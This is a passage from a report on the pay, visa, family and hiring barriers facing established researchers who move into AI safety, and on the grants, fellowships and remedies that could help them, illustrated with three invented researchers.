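A stay can be split into separate visits. The University of Amsterdam's *Global South Fellowship Scheme welcomes first cohort of fellows* lists a researcher from an Indian institute in Kolkata who planned to visit from March to May 2026 and again from September to December. The scheme covers science in general, not AI safety in particular, and each visitor has a host at the university. Two visits like these would let the mathematician plan a project in person, work on it at home and return to discuss the results, without the children changing schools.

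Halfway through any stay, a visitor should ask directly whether their mentor would recommend them for a job and what is still missing. If the answer is polite but vague, there is still time to change the project. By the last week it is too late, and the visitor may go home with a paper but without a job reference.

### Safety research from a university post

A professor can also move into AI safety without leaving their current post. They need no permit, keep their salary and tenure, and can supervise doctoral students, which the field badly needs. A grant pays for time away from teaching, for postdocs and for computing.

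| Funder | Size of award | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country, after checks |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | British and foreign universities and nonprofits |
| Schmidt Sciences, smaller awards | Up to $1 million over 1–3 years | Universities and nonprofits in any country, with charity status or an equivalent |
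| Schmidt Sciences, larger awards | $1–5 million over 1–3 years | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | Varies | Depends on the call |

The Alignment Project pays all eligible costs, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. AISI's main criterion for a university was whether the university could receive money from its own country's research funding agency. Most public universities in India and Nigeria probably can. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor, so a newcomer who was shortlisted could make a useful contact even without winning funding.

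The fund is currently closed. In February 2026 the British government expected a second round that summer, but AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026 and plans other academic grants instead. The AISI Challenge Fund offers smaller sums, and applicants should check whether it is open before drafting an application.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funds research on why advanced models pursue unintended goals and how people can measure and oversee them. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the award sizes for the 2026 call, which closed in May. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), foreign institutions can apply if they have American charity status or an equivalent, so a university doesn't need to register as a charity in the United States. In a related programme,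 described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a service called NGOsource checks whether a foreign institution has equivalent status. Institutions that qualify can lead the project and receive the money directly.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In its 2025 call for technical research, it planned to give about $40 million in grants, from credits for using AI models to money for new organisations. It has no standard award, so a professor with an unusual plan can reasonably send a short enquiry first.

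#### What a grant buys in India

Suppose the mathematician wins £200,000, or $260,000, for two years. The costs below are invented but plausible.

| Item | Two years |
|---|---|
| Half of the mathematician's salary | $40,000 |
| Two postdocs at $20,000 a year each | $80,000 |
| Computing | $70,000 |
| Visits to London and Berkeley | $20,000 |
| The university's overheads | $50,000 |
| Total | $260,000 |

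The same money would pay one researcher at a Bay Area nonprofit $180,000 a year for about 17 months. In India it pays for three people, two of them full-time, though possibly none of them has worked on safety before. The mathematician's income doesn't rise, because the grant only replaces half of the salary the university was already paying.

The computing budget is small for experimental work. Anthropic's computing budget of $15,000 a month for each fellow would come to $360,000 over two years, more than the whole grant. A mathematician who proves theorems about learning may need hardly any computing, but a physicist who wants to train models would have to ask for a much larger award or get time on a university cluster.

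#### Getting the grant and the money

Winning a grant is the difficult part, since the Alignment Project funded only about 7% of applications. If the mathematician applied to three funders that decided independently, with a 7% chance at each, the chance of at least one grant would be about 20%. The Alignment Project's winners came from only eight countries, according to a government announcement reproduced by Granted AI. A professor outside the main research countries may want a co-applicant who already works in the field.

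Grant payments can also cause trouble. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out monthly payments in arrears, made after the researcher reports on agreed milestones, with one advance payment possible in exceptional cases. On a one-year grant of £50,000, a Nigerian university would have to cover about $5,400 itself in the first month, which is two-thirds of the statistician's annual salary. An applicant should ask for the advance while negotiating the grant. Indian universities may need a registration or an exemption under the law on foreign contributions, which they should arrange before signing.

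Professors who keep their posts at home mainly miss out on daily contact with others in the field. Without it, they can easily carry on with their old research under a new title, and colleagues in their department may not notice. Professors who have gone a year without comments on their work from anyone who does AI safety full-time should use some of their travel budget to meet people who do.

### Local groups

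People interested in AI safety have set up groups in many cities outside the main hubs. The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports African researchers, especially in governance. AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, has run courses and built a local community, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub has offered a place to meet and work. Such groups can provide company, seminars and introductions, and members living in their own country need no permit.

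Few local AI safety groups can pay a professor's salary. Many have only a handful of staff and rely on one or two grants, so a paid post may last only as long as the current funding. Before leaving a university for one of these groups, a researcher should ask how many people it pays, when its funding ends and what research it has published in the past year. A group that only teaches introductory courses may still be a good place to give a talk or find students.

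Most established researchers are better off keeping their university post and joining the group as an affiliate. They can supervise, and the group supplies younger people who know the safety literature. But the group depends on a few individuals, so if the founder moves to London, the seminars may stop within a month.

Visiting programmes can strengthen a local group for a while. The three-month fellowship in Cape Town brings mentors and about 20 researchers to a city where people already work on AI safety, and ends with a symposium. Someone based in South Africa could meet more specialists during the fellowship than in several years of video calls.

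### Arrangements for the three researchers

The physicist should try a summer in San Francisco first. American universities commonly pay professors for nine months' work a year, so if Anthropic runs another round and the university approves, the physicist could do a three-month Residency from June without taking leave. This could add at least $87,500 to the $140,000 salary. If the summer goes well, the physicist could then spend a paid sabbatical working full-time on safety at Constellation. By the time a permanent offer arrived, the physicist would have referees and a fair idea of whether they enjoyed the work, and would still have tenure.

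The mathematician has good reason to stay in India for the next four years, until the older child leaves school. A grant with two visits a year to London would suit the family best, but it has a 20% chance of success, so the mathematician also needs a backup. A part-time remote place at MATS would pay about $9,600 for 12 weeks at 20 hours a week, alongside the university salary. It might lead to a remote extension and a mentor who could support the next grant application. If a remote job at $80,000 came up, the mathematician should ask the university for two years of unpaid leave before resigning.

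The statistician should look for remote work with a British organisation, because the working hours are almost the same as at home and the statistician can stay near their parents. An employer is unlikely to offer remote work to someone it doesn't know, so the first step is a fellowship. A full-time remote place at MATS would pay $19,200 for 12 weeks, which is 2.4 times the statistician's annual salary, and needs no visa. MATS decides on remote places case by case, and much depends on the mentor, so it's worth choosing mentors who already work with people remotely.

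A first contract with a London nonprofit at even $30,000 a year would nearly quadruple the statistician's income. A future fellowship like the one in Cape Town would pay less but let the statistician meet people in person. The Cape Town fellowship's $9,000 is more than a year's salary at home, and it also covers housing and the flight. In either case, the statistician should ask the university for leave in writing and budget for reliable power and internet.

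## Which senior researchers are excluded, and how we would know

The physicist's plan of a trial summer followed by a sabbatical would fail for a colleague who has an Iranian passport or shares custody of a teenager. Nobody knows how many established researchers would move into AI safety if they could. Employers see the people who apply and sometimes learn why a candidate turned down an offer, but a professor in Tehran who reads the visa rules and gives up leaves no record. The requirements for entry therefore create a *selection effect*, a difference between the people who enter the field and those who could have entered it.

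### Estimating how many drop out

To estimate exclusion, start with everyone who is willing and able to do the work. Remove those who fail the first hurdle, apply the second hurdle only to the people who are left, and continue until the last:

people who can move = *N* × P(pay) × P(place | pay) × P(permit | pay, place) × P(family | pay, place, permit)

Here *N* is the starting number, and the bar means "among those who have already passed the earlier hurdles". The bar matters because the hurdles are correlated. Researchers with savings are more likely than others to hold a passport that makes permits easier to get, so the permit rate among people who can afford to move is probably higher than the rate for everyone.

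Suppose that 1,000 established researchers outside the United States are willing and able, and that 80% would pass the hurdle for pay, 70% for place, 50% for work permits and 60% for family. These rates are invented. If the hurdles were independent, 168 of the researchers could move (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6).

Now suppose that the 1,000 consist of two groups of 500 whose rates differ but average out to the same figures.

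| Invented pass rates | Well-placed group | Badly placed group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Place | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Permit | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Family | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Applying the hurdles to each group separately gives a very different answer:

| People left after each hurdle | Independent | Correlated | Badly placed people among the correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
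| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pay | 800 | 800 | 325 |
| Place | 560 | 590 | 163 |
| Permit | 280 | 388 | 24 |
| Family | 168 | 300 | 10 |

When the hurdles are correlated, 300 people can move, almost 80% more than before, but only ten of them come from the badly placed group. Correlation reduces the total number of people excluded because the same people fail several hurdles, but it also concentrates exclusion among them. In the extreme cases, the same four averages could allow 500 people to move or none.

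Researchers who are more likely to clear one hurdle can also be less likely to clear another. A 50-year-old is more likely than a 35-year-old to have the publications for an O-1A, but is also more likely to have a child in the middle of high school. If that pattern dominated, fewer than 168 could move.

Accurate figures for each hurdle would therefore not be enough, because someone would have to follow the same people through all four. Employers could easily do part of this by recording the citizenship, age and dependants of everyone who receives an offer, along with the reason when someone doesn't start. To reach people who never apply, someone would have to survey a random sample of professors in several countries, describe a real job with its salary and city, and ask what would stop them. No published survey seems to have done that for AI safety.

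### What 524 AI researchers said in 2019

The closest evidence is a survey of AI researchers in general. For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues contacted 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 (17%) completed the survey. They worked or studied in 27 countries, mostly in North America and Western Europe, and 91% were men.

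One question asked respondents which countries they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among those not already living in a given country, 58% chose the United States, 35% the United Kingdom, 28% Canada, 25% Switzerland and 16% France. Overall, 10% chose China, but the share was 53% among those who took their first degree there.

Another question asked what mattered to them in moving to a new country. They could choose as many answers as they liked.

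| Consideration | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Friends, family and other personal relations | 60% |
| Easy immigration or incentives in the new country | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the present country | 24% |

The 24% includes both citizens, who have no immigration difficulties at home, and foreigners. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore looked separately at people living outside the country of their first degree. Among them, 40% of those in the United States, 31% in Canada and 21% in Britain reported current immigration difficulties.

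The list included neither pay nor housing costs. Respondents who cared about salary would have had to type it in or count it under "professional opportunities", so we can't use the survey to rank pay against permits.

For the most quoted result, respondents said whether visa and immigration problems facing foreign researchers or students were a serious problem for high-quality AI research in the country where they worked. The ranges below are rough 95% margins calculated from the number of respondents.

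| Country of residence | Respondents | Saw a serious problem | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 209 | 69% | 63–75% |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 44% | 31–57% |
| Canada | 22 | 29% | 10–48% |

The American figure is clearly higher than the British one, but with only 22 Canadians, we can't tell whether Canada differs from Britain. In Switzerland, China, Germany and France, between 10% and 18% of respondents saw a serious problem. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the same survey, points out that these lower percentages may not mean those countries have better visa rules. Their AI sectors may simply need foreigners less.

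These percentages also reflect respondents' opinions about a country's research, so 69% is not the share of researchers American rules stopped. Everyone who answered for the United States already lived there, and anyone a consulate had turned away would have answered for another country.

The survey is seven years old, and the rules have changed almost completely since. In 2019 Britain was still in the European Union and had not opened the Global Talent visa. The H-1B lottery did not depend on wages, no proclamation barred Nigerians from J-1 visas, and the EB-1A approval rate had not fallen sharply. A repeat today would probably find more concern about the United States, but it is harder to guess whether concern about Britain would be higher or lower.

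Apart from age, the sample is a poor guide to established researchers from other fields. Everyone in it had published in machine learning, so they could apply for AI jobs without changing fields or explaining to a visa officer how a field such as number theory relates to neural networks. Respondents were also less cited than non-respondents and more likely to be at universities.

### What people changing careers report

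The 2026 interviews with professionals who averaged 15 years of experience come closer to covering senior researchers. The interviewers spoke to 18 people who had entered AI safety or were trying to, and to seven leaders and recruiters in the field. Most of the 18 came from areas such as technology, policy, law and government, so the interviews are better evidence about experienced professionals than about scientists.

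People often mentioned money. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three said they could afford the transition but knew others who couldn't, because much of the work that leads to a job is unpaid or badly paid. Three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship, and one person who had made the move successfully said the grants were hard to navigate from outside.

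The interviewees said less about location, apart from the difficulty of travelling to in-person work tests. Emily Marais made a similar complaint in the discussion under *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), where she wished for opportunities "that don't require relocating for months at a time".

Interviewees hardly mentioned permits beyond the visas needed for those tests, and nobody described losing a job because a government refused a permit. We can't conclude from this that refusals are rare, because most interviewees had responded to an earlier article on the same subject, so they already read about AI safety in English and still thought entry was possible.

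They complained mainly about hiring. One person went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine didn't know which qualifications or experience employers were looking for, and three organisations admitted that they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Seven people felt that carrying on was no longer sustainable. If the interviews are typical, many experienced candidates drop out before pay, location or work permits become an issue.

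### What the records show about nationality and age

Fellowships know a lot about their applicants but publish little about nationality or age. The most detailed figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses of the fellowship's applications, hosted outside its own website. One of them, *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, compares applicants by gender and race. In the summer 2026 round, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' standard, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysis doesn't cover nationality or age, and race is a poor substitute for nationality because a Nigerian in Lagos and a Black American in Chicago face different visa rules.

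Applicants' education is weak evidence of their seniority, since a 29-year-old and a professor can both hold a doctorate. According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in the sixth round to 28% (about 360 people) in the ninth. The figure for the tenth round is 8%, but the education shares for that round add up to only 75%, so the apparent drop is probably an error.

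The best public data on nationality concern effective altruism, the movement from which AI safety has recruited heavily. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% in the rest of Europe. Low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live, accounted for about 7%, and half of those respondents were in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. Few lived in Africa, South East Asia or the Middle East. Most respondents were between 20 and 40, and the median age was 31. All three invented researchers would be older than most people they met in this movement, and two would also come from countries where it has few members.

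About 34% of respondents in Britain came from another country, compared with 12% in the United States. Easier British visas might explain part of this difference, but so might Britain's closeness to EU countries, whose citizens could once move there freely.

Programmes outside the usual countries attract different people. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month programme in Cape Town that ended in April 2026. Its ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Almost no visa lets a Sudanese citizen enter the United States, so the location probably made a difference to at least one person. But the programme was for junior researchers.

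None of these records can measure exclusion on its own. If 7% of a group live in poorer countries, the reason could be visas, but it could also be that few people there applied or that those who did lost to stronger candidates.

### Whether there are simply too few posts

Permit rules may stop few people from entering AI safety because programmes and employers reject nearly all applicants, whether or not they need a visa. MATS made about 120 offers from 2,203 applications in its summer 2026 round, or 5%, down from 33% in summer 2022. One organisation in the career-change interviews received 670 applications for a single post. A commenter under *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* wrote of 300 to 500 applicants per post and of capable people who eventually give up.

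Even so, permits can change who gets the posts. In the correlated example, 300 people could move. If employers filled 30 posts from these 300 at random, on average one hire would come from the badly placed group. Without the permit hurdle, 407 people could move, 65 of them badly placed, and about five of the 30 hires would come from that group. Employers would still hire 30 people, but from a larger pool.

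A shortage of posts is also a better explanation for junior and operations jobs than for senior research. METR couldn't fill research posts it had money for, and supervisors are scarce across the field. When a post stays empty for months, a qualified candidate from abroad could add to the number of people working, at least if the employer recognises that they are qualified.

### Whether interest varies by region

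Some senior researchers may also be missing from AI safety because they don't want to work in it. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, those who had been undergraduates in North America considered a very bad outcome from advanced AI more likely than did those who had been undergraduates in Europe or Asia. Researchers with five years' experience or less were also more worried than those with more experience. Both patterns would reduce the number of willing professors in India or Nigeria even if there were no barriers to entering the field.

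Researchers in other regions may worry about different harms. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes a regional debate mostly about bias, jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign technology. Its author is a Brazilian who managed a programme on democracy and technology at the Oxford Internet Institute. A researcher who studies how safety measures fail in Portuguese may be doing work that a lab in San Francisco would value, but may not call it AI safety or look at AI safety job boards.

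But interest partly depends on opportunity. Few people spend two years learning a subject that no employer within reach will pay them to work on. The same essay reports that two of the region's best-known training programmes, in Brazil and Mexico, have closed, and that no Latin American university has a technical alignment lab. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub nevertheless has a couple of hundred members and publishes research, much of it from hackathons. AI Safety México ran a simultaneous hackathon in Mérida and Guadalajara, with remote participants from across the country. In Cape Town, about one in 100 applicants got one of ten places, which implies roughly 1,000 applications.

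So younger people, at least, are interested. There is much less evidence of interest among senior researchers, because they are unlikely to join hackathons or junior fellowships. The best sign of their interest is that the Alignment Project, which pays researchers where they already live, received proposals from 42 countries.

That fund also provides a rough test of how much permits matter. Its winners didn't need a visa, so visa rules can't explain why the field narrowed from 42 countries to eight. Other explanations include the strength of the proposals, the reputation of the universities or help from people who knew what the reviewers wanted. With 60 winners and applications probably concentrated in a few countries, chance could account for some of it too.

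### Whether acquaintances decide before visas do

Hiring through acquaintances is the strongest alternative to the visa explanation. In a small set of interviews, nearly all the senior staff at AI safety organisations said they usually filled operations and management jobs through personal connections. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* adds that applicants with the right skills may be rejected because they don't show cultural fit or an understanding of the field.

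MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how researchers fared in selection depending on their referees. Applicants could name two. Of the 250 who named someone at an AI safety organisation, 19.6% made at least one mentor group's list of candidates, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Applicants with a referee from a science outside AI, as most physicists would have, did hardly better than those without one (9.7% against 8.3%).

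A good reference may not cause all of that difference, because people who know someone at a safety organisation have often worked there and learned the subject. Among applicants who reached the last stage of the experimental track, having such a referee only weakly predicted success. If you picked one successful and one unsuccessful applicant at random, it would identify the successful one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

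The MATS scoring system puts researchers from distant fields at a disadvantage. In the experimental track, research skills make up half of an applicant's score, and MATS multiplies the research score by 0.6 if the experience is in a distant field. A physicist who would earn 90 points out of 100 for research then gets 54, less than a recent graduate with 60 points from directly relevant work. The discount may be reasonable, since mentors need people who can start quickly. It applies regardless of nationality, so visas don't explain this disadvantage.

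Selection is also fairly inaccurate. According to MATS, information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the round. The comparison covers only people who got in, which tends to understate how well applications predict ratings, but a rejection still isn't good evidence that an established scientist couldn't do the work.

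Visa problems and a lack of contacts are hard to separate, because researchers make contacts by travelling. *The Passports They Carry* (Yildiz, Cangönül and colleagues, 2026), a paper by seven political scientists, argues that visa procedures for conferences and short research trips deter many scholars from poorer countries, including some who are never refused a visa. The statistician might miss a workshop in Berkeley in 2026 because of these procedures, meet no one who could act as a referee, and lose a remote job in 2028 for lack of a reference. Nobody would count that as a visa problem, because the employer would have rejected the statistician as a stranger.

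For someone with an American or British passport, the most likely obstacles by far are the lack of a known referee and the competition for posts. For an Indian professor, these probably matter more than the work permit, since USCIS approves most O-1 petitions while fellowships reject most applicants. For a citizen of one of the 39 countries under the American restrictions, the permit alone could prevent a move to the United States, even if an employer wants to hire them.

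### The foreign-born researchers already in industry

Akcigit and colleagues found that American industry has drawn a growing share of its AI researchers from abroad, and that by 2011–2021 most were foreign-born. These findings seem to contradict the account above, because we would not expect them if the visa system excluded foreigners on a large scale.

But many of these people may have entered as students. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes in the United States were born abroad. If half of them and all the American-born students stayed after graduating, half of the new researchers would be foreign-born, even if no professor from abroad had ever received a work permit.

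A student who arrives at 23 can usually work for a few years after graduating, can enter the H-1B lottery several times and qualifies for the extra 20,000 places for people with American degrees. Students that young also tend not to have children. The mathematician, who has an Indian doctorate, would arrive at 46 with a family of four and none of these advantages. The industry figures are good evidence that being foreign doesn't bar people from AI research in America, but they are almost no help in judging the chances of people who first try to enter in mid-career. Separating the foreign-born by age at arrival would show how many first came at that stage.

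### Who is probably excluded

Nationality is the clearest reason senior researchers are excluded. A Nigerian or Iranian researcher can fail to get into the United States despite an excellent record, a willing employer and plenty of money. An Indian researcher can often get in but may wait too long for permanent residence. Britain is in principle open to all of them.

Having dependants probably excludes the next largest group of senior researchers. The evidence is best for parents of teenagers, though it comes from moves within the United States. Having dependants may also exclude more women than men. Many of these researchers are delayed by several years rather than permanently excluded, but four years is a long time in a field that changes this fast.

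Lack of savings excludes people who would easily repay the cost within months of starting, including the statistician. It also affects academics in rich countries who have debts, or who support relatives and can't go three months without pay. Nobody has counted them, and the career-change interviews included only people who could afford to try.

Exclusion by discipline is the hardest to judge. A philosopher or an ecologist will find fewer posts than a statistician, may fail a coding test, and will struggle to show a visa officer acclaim in the new field. Some employers reject these applicants by mistake because they can't assess unfamiliar credentials, while others are right that the applicant's skills don't fit the job. Only a work trial would show which rejections were mistaken, and outsiders seldom get one.

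These disadvantages add up for some people and are offset for others. A rich Iranian physicist with no children can move to London, while a British ecologist with two teenagers and a mortgage in Leeds may find accepting a job in Berkeley harder than getting one.

### What each remedy would change

The table shows which of four remedies would bring in each of the three invented researchers, assuming an employer or funder already wanted that researcher.

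| Remedy | Physicist | Mathematician | Statistician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Yes, at poorer nonprofits | Partly, since the partner may still be unable to work | No |
| Legal help | No difference | Yes | Not for America, possibly for Britain |
| Offices elsewhere | Little difference | Yes, in India or London | Yes, in Nigeria, or in London if someone pays the visa costs first |
| Grants at home | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the money arrives in advance |

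Higher pay would most help people who already have the right to work. A nonprofit in Berkeley could remove the physicist's main obstacle by raising its offer from $120,000 to $185,000. The statistician would already accept any of the advertised salaries, so raising them would make no difference.

Legal help is cheap by comparison. A lawyer who charges $15,000 might get the mathematician an O-1A, and could also protect the older child's place in the green-card queue by advising an early petition. But a lawyer can't make USCIS process a Nigerian's petition while it has suspended such cases.

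Offices outside the United States avoid the American rules. Willemyns expects American companies to open offices abroad when they can't easily bring people in, and wants Britain to attract them with faster sponsor licences and help with tax registration. A London office would suit the mathematician's family if both partners found work. An office in Lagos or Bengaluru would admit more people who can't move, but it would need at least one senior person whom colleagues elsewhere trust. Otherwise it may end up training juniors for jobs abroad, as the Latin American essay says of much of its region.

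A grant to work from home in their own country is the only remedy here that would include all three. It suits researchers with teenage children or elderly parents, and those with almost any passport. The main limits are that few applicants win one and that those who do may stay isolated. It also does little for someone whose university can't receive foreign money. BlueDot Impact has awarded $12.6 million in grants, some to people changing careers, so professors aren't limited to the large research funds.

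The cost per researcher varies widely with the type of support. The mathematician's imagined grant of $260,000 would support half a professor and two postdocs in India for two years. It would also cover 17 legal bills of $15,000, or a one-year raise of $49,000 for five people. For short programmes abroad, the Cape Town fellowship is a useful guide. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives the stipend as $3,000 a month, and stipends make up 46% of the budget in AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. That implies a total of about $20,000 per fellow for three months, so $260,000 would pay for 13 fellows. The organisers had room for 15 but raised enough money for only ten.

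Legal help looks like the best value for a researcher who already has an offer and comes from a country whose citizens can get a permit. For everyone else, a funder would probably do better to start with grants for work in the researcher's home country and pay for two or three trips a year to meet colleagues in countries the researcher can enter. The statistician needs less than any of this. If a London employer has made an offer and the statistician can get an endorsement, about $5,030 for a three-year visa, a flight and an advance on the first month's rent would be enough, as long as someone else pays these costs upfront.
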